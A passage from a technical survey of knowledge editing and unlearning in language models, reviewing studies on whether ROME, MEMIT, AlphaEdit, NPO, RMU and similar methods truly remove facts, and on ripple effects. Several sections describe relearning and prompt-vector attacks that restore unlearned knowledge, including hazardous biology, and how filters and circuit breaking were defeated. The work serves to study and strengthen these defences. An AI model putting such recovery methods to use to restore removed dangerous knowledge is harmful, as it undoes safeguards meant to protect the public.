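These results seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on individual facts. For 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect and ROME's success at each of several layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

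Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, although they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. MEMIT can change thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

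Hase and colleagues then altered the editing task to make it more like tracing. In the version closest to tracing, the edit had to restore the true answer to a prompt whose subject had been corrupted with noise. Tracing results predicted editing success in this version, but they explained only a small part of the variance, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

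The main result is limited because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. Tracing doesn't help to choose a layer when editing works at nearly all of them, but it may still correctly identify where the model recalls a fact.

Causal tracing is used to find a state that can restore the old answer, whereas editing requires a place where a new signal can override it. These places can differ because all layers add to the same residual stream. An edit at layer 6 can add a strong signal for "Paris" even if layers 16 to 20 still add one for "Seattle". The edit then succeeds without changing the weights that produce the old answer.

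This also means that immediate success is a poor measure of whether an edit reached the right mechanism. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) asked which edits best resist recovery of the original fact. They distinguished the components that look up a fact from those that extract it and put it in the form the prompt asks for. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they found the lookup layers by training classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations and picking the MLP layers where accuracy rose sharply. The answers in the Counterfact dataset are too varied for this method, so they looked for the MLP blocks that contributed most to the answer through the extraction components.

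They then fine-tuned only the lookup layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, mostly to change sets of 16 or 64 facts. For comparison, they also trained the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random, as well as whole models. Edits to the lookup layers held up best on multiple-choice questions about the facts. When the researchers retrained the edited models on the old answers to half of the facts, the old answers to the other half came back more slowly or not at all in models with edited lookup layers. Training components chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model, and it mainly changed extraction.

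In one version of the retraining test, all the edited athletes originally played the same sport, so a model retrained on half of them could do well on the other half just by learning to say "basketball" again. The version with athletes from three sports is less open to this shortcut.

Guo and colleagues therefore agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but not about localisation in general. Knowing where a model looks up a fact may not help an editor change the answer, but it seems to help make the change last. Guo and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning, so edits made with ROME or AlphaEdit might not become as robust if applied to the same layers.

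### What the edited layer loses

At the edited layer, ROME replaces the old value for the exact key k\*. For a given k\*, v\* and C, its formula subtracts the whole of the old output Wk\*, so nobody could work out that output from the edited matrix. In the two-dimensional example, if W had started with rows (5, 0) and (0, 1), its old output for the key (1, 0) would have been (5, 0), but the same edit would still have produced the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

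After an edit, the rest of the model may still supply the old fact. Suppose two layers each add (1, 0) to the residual stream, where the first number supports "Seattle" and the second supports "Paris". The total is (2, 0), so the model answers "Seattle". To change the answer by editing one layer, gradient descent has to find a value that outweighs the other layer's contribution, such as (0, 4). The total is then (1, 4), and the model answers "Paris". Deleting the edited layer's contribution leaves (1, 0), and the model answers "Seattle" again. If the edited layer had been the only source of the fact, deleting its contribution would leave (0, 0), which supports neither answer.

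Researchers can test whether an old fact survives by disabling the edit without putting the original weights back. If the old answer returns, it came from something the edit didn't change. That could be another layer, or the same layer's response to keys slightly different from k\*, since k\* is only an average.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, disabled edits with a mask that sets some of the edited matrix's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained a single mask to work across 3,000 ROME edits, each made in a separate copy of the model. The training objective favored masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, removed no more than about 10% of the weights, and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

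They then applied the mask to 1,700 other edits. The original answer became more probable than the edited one in 82% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for Llama 3.2 and 68% for Qwen2.5, up from less than 2% in each model. Masks for MEMIT did about as well, at 70 to 78%. The training and test edits covered the same ten types of fact, such as a person's native language. On ten new types, without retraining, the ROME mask scored 77% for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama 3.2.

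Holmov and colleagues propose excess attention as the mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit increases the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35-fold. Later attention layers then add far more support for the new answer than they did for the original one, while later MLP blocks behave much as before. The average probability of the answer rises from 0.045 to 0.866. The mask removes most of attention's extra contribution, which suggests that edits suppress the old fact without erasing it.

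The measurements support only part of this account. They show how much the attention layers add to the answer's score, but a head can add more by copying a stronger signal, without attending more to the subject. So there is better evidence that attention passes on an amplified signal than that it has shifted towards the subject.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They describe the masked weights as necessary for editing, but more than a third of the edits still succeeded without them. Masking an equal number of random weights would show how much of the drop depends on which weights are masked.

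### Recovering the old answer with a prompt

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, changed the input to edited models without changing their weights. Their method, MEMENTO, places 16 vectors in front of the prompt. They trained these vectors on 1,000 edited facts to favour the original answers and match the unedited model's predictions, then tested them on 1,000 other edited facts. The study covers GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and five editing methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME.

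On average, MEMENTO restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80.07% of the facts it had not been trained on. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 80%, 82% and 85% in the three models. A version that used ordinary text instead of trained vectors restored 49.0%, so someone who can only type prompts could also bring back many of the old predictions once they had a suitable text.

Part of the effect comes from weakening the edit. ROME and MEMIT change a layer's output only to the extent that the current key overlaps with the edited one, and the added vectors alter the keys. In models edited with MEMIT, this reduced the edit's contribution by 64 to 87%. The reduction was similar for facts that MEMENTO failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not enough to recover a fact. Presumably the rest of the model must also still produce the old answer, which it may do for only some facts.

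### Does the recovery method supply the answer?

A method trained on original answers might be teaching them to the model again. Neither the mask nor MEMENTO can have memorised the individual test answers, because the researchers tested both on facts outside the training set. But both could have learned which answers are common. The 3,000 edits used to train the mask had only 236 different original answers, so the mask could have scored higher by favouring common languages or countries. The results on new types of fact make this less likely to explain most of the effect, although the lower score for Llama 3.2 means it remains possible.

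A further problem is that MEMENTO also improves unedited models. Averaged over the three models, it raised the share of answers that another language model judged correct from 35.8% to 55.1%. Under a stricter rule, requiring the response to begin with the reference answer, the share rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. The larger gain under the stricter rule suggests that the vectors partly teach the model to state an answer straight away. MEMENTO therefore does more than undo edits, and Baser and colleagues acknowledge that recovering an answer does not prove that the old knowledge is intact.

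The stronger evidence comes from a method that trains nothing and never sees the original answers or weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are vectors of length 1, and the singular values σᵢ are ordered from largest to smallest. ROME adds a strong rank-one change, so the edit should appear mainly in the first few pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to ROME's change. Youssef and colleagues deleted the largest pieces and checked whether the model then predicted the same next token as the unedited model.

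Youssef and colleagues restored the original token for 94.5% of 310 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by deleting 11 pieces. The best results in the other models were 80% for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B and 63% for Qwen2.5. With nothing deleted, each model produced the original token for at most 1% of edits. They chose how many pieces to delete based on these results, but similar numbers worked almost as well.

AlphaEdit was harder to reverse because its changes are less concentrated in the largest pieces. The researchers had to delete 475 pieces from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL to restore 81% of the original tokens. In Llama-3-8B, they had to delete 2,162 pieces, over half of each edited matrix's total, to restore 64%. Since the original token often came back even after so many pieces were deleted, much of what produces it is probably elsewhere in the network.

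*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for undoing some edits while keeping others. It shrinks individual entries of the singular vectors with the largest singular values, guided by a rough reference model made from the edited weights alone. The researchers made 100 edits and then tried to reverse 50 of them. On Counterfact, the model's next token for those 50 facts matched the unedited model's 96% of the time for ROME in GPT-2 XL, but only 50% for AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B, where 26% had already matched before the reversal. The other 50 facts kept their edited answers 74% of the time for ROME and 57% for AlphaEdit, so separate edits are partly entangled in the weights.

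| Study | Editing methods | Trained on original answers? | Result on Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmov and colleagues | ROME, MEMIT | Yes | Original answer beats the new one for 68–82% of new edits |
| Baser and colleagues | MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT, CoME | Yes | Original top prediction returns for 80% of new edits |
| Youssef and colleagues | ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, MEND | No | Original next token returns for 55–95% of edits |
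| Jiang and colleagues | ROME, SimIE, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | No | Original next token after reversal for 50–98% of selected edits |

The methods that don't use the original answers cannot have supplied them, so recovery is not just a product of training. But a reversed model can match the unedited model's next token without recovering a fact. In one of Youssef and colleagues' examples, the unedited Qwen2.5 continued the prompt "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of", and so did the reversed model. This counts as a success, although neither continuation included the place where he died.

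The mask results have a similar weakness, because a model can prefer the right answer without having stored the fact. A model that was never trained on text about the actress Danielle Darrieux might still predict from her name that she spoke French. Removing an edit would bring back that prediction as easily as a stored fact. A useful control would be to edit a claim about an invented person and then apply the recovery method. Any confident "original" answer it produced could not have come from a stored fact about that person.

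### Negation and true-or-false questions

If an edit replaces a fact, the model should also use the new fact in sentences of a different form. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine methods: MEMIT, RECT, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, AlphaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. They made 2,000 edits per dataset in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. The researchers then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", to which "English" is now a wrong answer.

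After Llama-3-8B was edited with AlphaEdit, it gave the new answer to 95.6% of the ordinary Counterfact prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones. The researchers also made edits using negated sentences, such as "is not English". The model then answered 83.0% of the ordinary prompts with the word that the edit had denied.

This happens partly because these methods write the new value at the last token of the subject's name, which the model processes before it reaches "is" or "is not". At that point, the key is the same in both sentences, so the edited layer adds the same push towards "English". Only later computation can account for the negation, and it may not overcome the push.

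The failure was rare on another dataset, WikiData-Counterfact, where AlphaEdit's new answers appeared after only 4.2% of the negated prompts, though its success on ordinary prompts was also lower, at 65.4%. The main results lack a comparison with unedited models. If the original Llama often continued "is not" with "French", then answering "English" after the edit would reflect its general difficulty with negation. The edit would have swapped one answer for the other, and the model would be making the same mistake with the new fact as it had with the old one.

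In the more revealing true-or-false test, Liu and colleagues had the edited models classify statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". In Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 86.0% of ordinary Counterfact prompts, but the model answered "true" to the new fact only 31.2% of the time. For MEMIT, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models answered "false" more often than chance would predict. This would happen if the old facts survived and influenced the answers, but also if the models had a general tendency to answer "false".

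### How long edits last

Later changes to the weights can also weaken an edit. As a baseline for their own method, Jiang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to reverse 50 of 100 edits, then checked the other 50. When AlphaEdit had also made the original edits in Llama-3-8B, the model still gave the edited answer for 79% of the remaining facts on Counterfact, but only 46% on ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions. This loss of earlier edits is one side effect of editing, along with ripple effects and the damage that many edits can do to a model.

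Yinjie Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* that ordinary fine-tuning also weakens edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, though how much varies widely.

The two-dimensional example shows how this could happen even if the fine-tuning data never mention the fact. The edit applies in full only when the subject produces the key (1, 0). If training changes the earlier layers so that the same subject produces (0.8, 0.6), the edited matrix adds only 80% of the change. As the key moves further from (1, 0), the matrix adds less, and the old answer can return from any layer that still supplies it.

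## Does unlearning take knowledge out of the weights?

Someone who edits a fact chooses the new answer, but unlearning has no new answer to aim for. The usual ideal is the model that the same training would have produced without the data. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, state this precisely. Training involves chance, so both retraining and unlearning can end at many different weights. An unlearning method meets their standard if, for every set S of possible weights,

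P(unlearned weights are in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained weights are in S) + ζ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and ζ are both 0, nobody could tell from the weights whether the developer had unlearned the data or never used it. This is stricter than the behavioural definition of unlearning, because it applies to the weights themselves.

Retraining a large model just to make this comparison is usually too expensive. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a version for single facts. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer Y had been different, training would have produced slightly different weights θ. The unlearning process U has removed the fact only if its result bears no trace of that difference:

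I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from the model's other knowledge.

### What the methods change

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the texts it should forget. This does nothing to protect other knowledge, so gradient difference adds a second term, the loss on texts the model should keep, and minimises

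−L_forget + α L_retain

Negative preference optimization (NPO) resembles DPO with only the rejected response y⁻. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is

−log σ( −β log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) )

With β = 1, NPO pushes down the response's log-probability with strength 0.5 at the start and about 0.01 once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value. Under gradient ascent, the push would stay at full strength. NPO is therefore less likely to wreck the model, but it also does little to further change the weights behind an answer that is already improbable.

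At chosen layers, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for unwanted texts towards a random direction and keeps those for other texts close to their original values.

In the first section's two-equation example, gradient ascent and NPO could produce either the edit to h or the edit to y, since their losses depend only on the output. RMU disturbs h directly, but this doesn't guarantee that it removes the knowledge. A network could satisfy RMU's loss by learning to add a disturbance when it detects unwanted text, which would leave the original computation of h in place.

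### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the facts it was meant to forget usually brings them back quickly. This is little evidence by itself that the facts were still in the weights, because the fine-tuning also teaches them, and no particular number of steps separates recovering a fact from learning it again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts into two sets, T and V, then retraining the unlearned model on T and testing it on V. Learning when one event happened does not reveal when an unrelated event happened, so if accuracy on V rises, the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

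They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. The facts came from three sets of multiple-choice questions about knowledge from pretraining, the long first round of training on general text. One set covered dates of twentieth-century events, one came from the exam benchmark MMLU, and one came from WMDP, a benchmark of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The researchers retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They measured

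recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had cost no more than 5% of accuracy on other material.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge is recovered, because a model that knows nothing can still guess correctly. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

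Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of those birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other unlearned birthdays raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect a mechanism that training has disconnected from the output. It could still fail if a model suppressed each fact differently, because restoring one fact would not help restore the others. It also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

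### Separating recovery from repair and new learning

Many studies use less careful tests. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten news articles, then tested them on the forgotten set. A model unlearned with NPO went from 0.3 to 41.5 on a measure of verbatim recall. But one unlearned with its variant SimNPO reached 78.9, well above the 56.3 the model scored before unlearning. Fine-tuning must have taught it some of the text, so we can't tell from these scores how much knowledge had survived.

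*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) gives the unlearned model and a reference model the same retraining, then subtracts the reference model's rate of revived answers from the unlearned model's. The difference is the recovery beyond what the retraining newly taught.

Retraining can also repair general damage from unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B that had been unlearned with gradient ascent. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by 16.5 percentage points and its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so it had partly repaired a model that gradient ascent had broken. Three Llama-3.1-8B models with similar damage stayed broken and regained at most 1.2 points on the forgotten material. Low recovery may therefore mean only that unlearning damaged the model too badly for retraining to repair.

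Methods also differ in how much they suppress to begin with, which complicates comparisons. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses Deeb and Roger's design but reports accuracy after retraining minus accuracy before. A method that barely suppresses anything leaves little to recover, so it can score well on this measure. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning. Its own method, which targets minor components of a model's representations, still led to less recovery, so methods differ in more than how much they initially suppress.

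Some knowledge that survives unlearning can be detected without further training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that matched a retrained model on the phrasings used for unlearning. On new phrasings of the same facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which means a probability about 17 times as high. Between 77% and 87% of the models produced by gradient ascent, NPO and a similar method failed this test on new phrasings. Methods that directly changed selected weights generalised better across phrasings but damaged other knowledge.

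The result depends on what the model learned before unlearning. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) trained a vision-language model on several orderings of each question's options so that it would learn the content and not just the layout. After unlearning, the models answered some of the forgotten questions wrongly when the options were in their original order. On the ScienceQA benchmark, they answered 25% of these questions correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for a retrained model. On the MMBench benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%, so this test found almost no hidden knowledge there.

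### Going back along the path of erasure

Recovery tests on a large model show that some knowledge survived unlearning, but not where it is stored. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough to inspect. Each had two layers and learned a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x₆, x₁₅, x₁₁ and x₁₀ are all true". The network had to answer "yes" when at least one clause was true. Its first-layer weights show which variables belong to which clause, so each clause can stand for a piece of knowledge.

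The researchers made the networks forget one clause, or sometimes two, by using gradient ascent, subtracting a task vector (the weight change from further training on the clause), or training a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only. They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data). A clause counted as recovered when the network recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table covers formulas whose clauses share no variables.

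| Unlearning method | Median epochs to recover, trained on the forgotten clause | Median epochs to recover, trained on other clauses | Runs not recovered, trained on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| New network | 17 | none recovered | 100% |

Training on other clauses often restored the forgotten clause, even though no example showed it. After gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, the weights for the clause still pointed in almost the same direction as before. In the new network, the clause's weights were on average at right angles to the original ones.

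To find out how recovery happened, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in each neuron's weights for a clause. One, d₀, is the difference between the erased and original networks. The other, d_f, is the change during later fine-tuning. They split d_f into a part along d₀ and a part at right angles to it, then computed

parallel fraction = ‖part of d_f along d₀‖ / ‖d_f‖

With unrelated training data, the average fraction was between 0.96 and 1.00 after task-vector erasure and between 0.77 and 0.99 after gradient ascent. Random directions would give about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight. Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves the weights back along the path of erasure, because clauses share features and training on some restores features that others need.

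The movement was clearly not random, but the measure doesn't establish the explanation. It uses lengths, so it would also equal 1 if the weights had moved further in the direction of erasure, although the return of the clause makes a reversal more likely. All variables in a clause play the same role, so almost any training might raise or lower their weights together, and two such changes would be parallel whatever caused them. A useful control would apply the same fine-tuning to a network that never learned the clause. Language models are also far more complicated than these networks, so they may not show the same pattern.

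### Relearning from harmless text

Fine-tuning can also restore forgotten material that the training text does not contain. The paper introducing BLUR, an earlier benchmark, concluded that recovery depends mainly on whether the text shares a topic with the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. When they equalized the number of updates and took each model's best score, related text lost most of its advantage. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much of it as passages about Harry Potter did.

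They suggest that recovery depends more on shared syntax, which they measure from the number of single-character changes d needed to turn one string into another:

similarity = 1 − d / length of the longer string

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Their main experiment used TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors. Llama-2-7b-chat had learned facts about 200 of them and then unlearned ten authors. The forgotten questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One retraining set asked other questions about the forgotten authors and had an average similarity of 0.23 to the forgotten questions. The other asked for the full names of different authors and had a similarity of 0.45. After the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored no names, while retraining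 on the second restored them after a few updates.

The first set's questions and answers contained the forgotten authors' names, which gave it an advantage. The second set contained none of them, so the names the model recovered must have come from its weights. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Retraining restored the phrases and, with them, the names. The suppression was therefore partly tied to the form of the question and answer.

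The remedy was to paraphrase the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the names did not return, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. The original suppression was therefore narrow, but the broader version may not have removed the names either, since retraining on other data might still bring them back.

### Recent knowledge is easier to unlearn

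TOFU's questions are about fictional authors, so the model had to learn about them through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge learned this way is easier to remove. They fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then tried to make it forget them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, then models unlearned with these two methods did little better than guessing.

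Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that read images and text. They matched real faces with synthetic people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and fine-tuned the models on the invented items. When they applied NPO with identical settings to both, performance on the invented items collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

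They also give a theoretical reason. A developer can unlearn fine-tuned knowledge at no cost to the knowledge the model had before by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such starting point. If γ is the required drop in the score for the unwanted knowledge, they prove, under their assumptions, that the score for other knowledge falls by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

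where μ, K and ε₀ are constants. This can be read as a minimum distance γ/K that the weights must move, with a cost that grows with the square of the distance. The bound is positive only if μγ is greater than 2Kε₀. The assumptions also rule out any change to the weights that removes the unwanted knowledge and nothing else, so the proof does not apply to a network designed to allow such a change.

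The difference matters because many benchmarks test whether a method removes facts the model learned in fine-tuning, while developers mostly want to remove what models learned in pretraining. A method can pass such a benchmark and still leave dangerous knowledge in the model.

### What hidden states can retain

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a model's hidden states can keep information that its outputs do not reveal. The unembedding matrix W turns the final hidden state R into token scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If there are two tokens and W has rows (1, 2) and (−1, 2), a hidden state (r₁, r₂) gives the scores r₁ + 2r₂ and −r₁ + 2r₂. Since r₂ adds the same amount to both scores, it does not affect the probabilities, and a model could keep an answer it was trained to forget in r₂.

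They turn this idea into a theorem about a sensitive quantity S, such as the meaning of the right answer. They write the hidden state's position along some direction as μ_S + ζ, where μ_S depends on S and ζ is random noise with variance τ². The number ε limits how much that direction can affect the output. The theorem states that

information about S in R ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)
information about S in the output, given the text so far ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

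N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. With a variance of 1, τ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the hidden state contains at least 1.2 nats of information about S, while the output contains at most 0.01.

The theorem's assumptions do not fit an ordinary transformer. The theorem requires noise that is independent of the text so far, but the network computes its hidden state from that text and adds no noise. For the same reason, once the text is given, the output adds no information about S even in a model that has unlearned nothing. The first bound is also vacuous when S has only a few possible values, such as 1948 and 1949, because N is then 0. The two-token example is still valid, but experiments are needed to test whether real unlearning methods hide knowledge this way.

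Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes knowledge by training a new decoder on the hidden states of each layer. A model unlearned with NPO output 2004 when asked what year a certain party took place, but a decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. Decoders also recovered news text from models whose own verbatim recall was close to zero.

However, the researchers trained each decoder on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the rest, and the main results include no decoder trained on a model that never saw the material. Some of the recovered answers could therefore come from the decoders' own training. More convincing evidence comes from the researchers' own method, PARS, which trains a model to make such decoders fail. After retraining on the news articles, verbatim recall was 26.8 with PARS and between 39.5 and 78.9 with the other methods. On TOFU,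 though, PARS did no better than NPO after retraining.

### Identical answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to produce perfect outputs is enough to remove knowledge from its weights. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students matched the oracle almost exactly.

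When the researchers then trained all three models on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. The student that started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. An arithmetic experiment, in which the oracle had not learned multiplication or division, gave the same result. Since the students' outputs were nearly identical, the difference must have come from what remained in the weights. This is strong evidence that no method can guarantee it has removed knowledge by producing the right outputs alone.

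Distillation can make unlearned knowledge harder to recover. A developer suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learns only from those outputs, so it can't copy computations that don't affect them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, distilled models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they imitated, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. In Kodama and colleagues' experiments, too, the new network was the one that almost never recovered a clause from unrelated data.

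Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old network but makes the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80% as much computation. The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model. It improved resistance to relearning hazardous knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the weaker results came from too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

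### Keeping knowledge out or confining it

Filtering the training data prevents the knowledge from forming. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents without a noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. Training on Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on questions about that biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's activations on harmful text.

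Real filters make mistakes in choosing which documents to remove. *DETER* (2026) estimates that a medical filter set to its best balance of errors would leave 15% of medical documents in the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering single tokens gives a better trade-off than filtering whole documents, and that the benefit grew with model size.

Another approach controls where the model stores what it learns, on the assumption that some unwanted text will end up in the training data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed it into a method called SGTM in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted topic. Text labelled as unwanted can update only these weights. The model processes some of the other text with the reserved weights switched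 off, so that it learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled text can update every weight, but if the labels miss some unwanted text, most of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved weights. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without labels. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many.

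Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much training on a mixture of biology and other articles it took to restore that knowledge to the level of an ordinary model.

| How the model lost biology | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
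| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved weights, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM also raised the loss on general topics, so part of the last result may reflect a slightly weaker model. When the researchers stopped training a filtered model early to match that loss, it and the SGTM model relearned at similar rates in the later stages. The models are also tiny by current standards.

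*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries something similar on already trained models whose MLP blocks are divided into experts, only some of which are used for each token. It trains new experts on the hazardous material while the original experts learn to work without the new ones, and the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays. Recovery tests are even more important here than for SGTM, because the knowledge starts out in the original experts.

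Filtering and SGTM change how the weights are first trained, distillation trains new weights, and RMU and gradient ascent adjust weights that already contain the knowledge. The effects of the first three are harder to reverse, but they cannot stop a model from learning the material again or using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with further fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tested.

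## What else changes when a mechanism is edited?

Editing a model can cause three separate problems. Consequences that ought to follow from the edit may not follow, unrelated behaviours may change, and general damage may accumulate over many edits. Suppose a developer edits a model to say that a footballer has moved from a Spanish club to an English one. The model may still say he plays in the Spanish league. It may also change his nationality, which the move should not affect. After thousands of such edits, it may stop writing coherent sentences.

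In a causal model, replacing one equation changes only the variables that depend on it. An edit to a player's club should therefore also change his league, which depends on the club, but not his nationality. Checking for side effects tests whether the edit replaced one mechanism in the simple model the developer had in mind.

### Ripple effects around one fact

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the facts related to each edit into those that should change with it and those that should not. They tested five editing methods on GPT-J with the RippleEdits benchmark.

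| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should stay and changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed reached their new values, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. The second figure may understate the damage, because facts that the original model got wrong count as unchanged.

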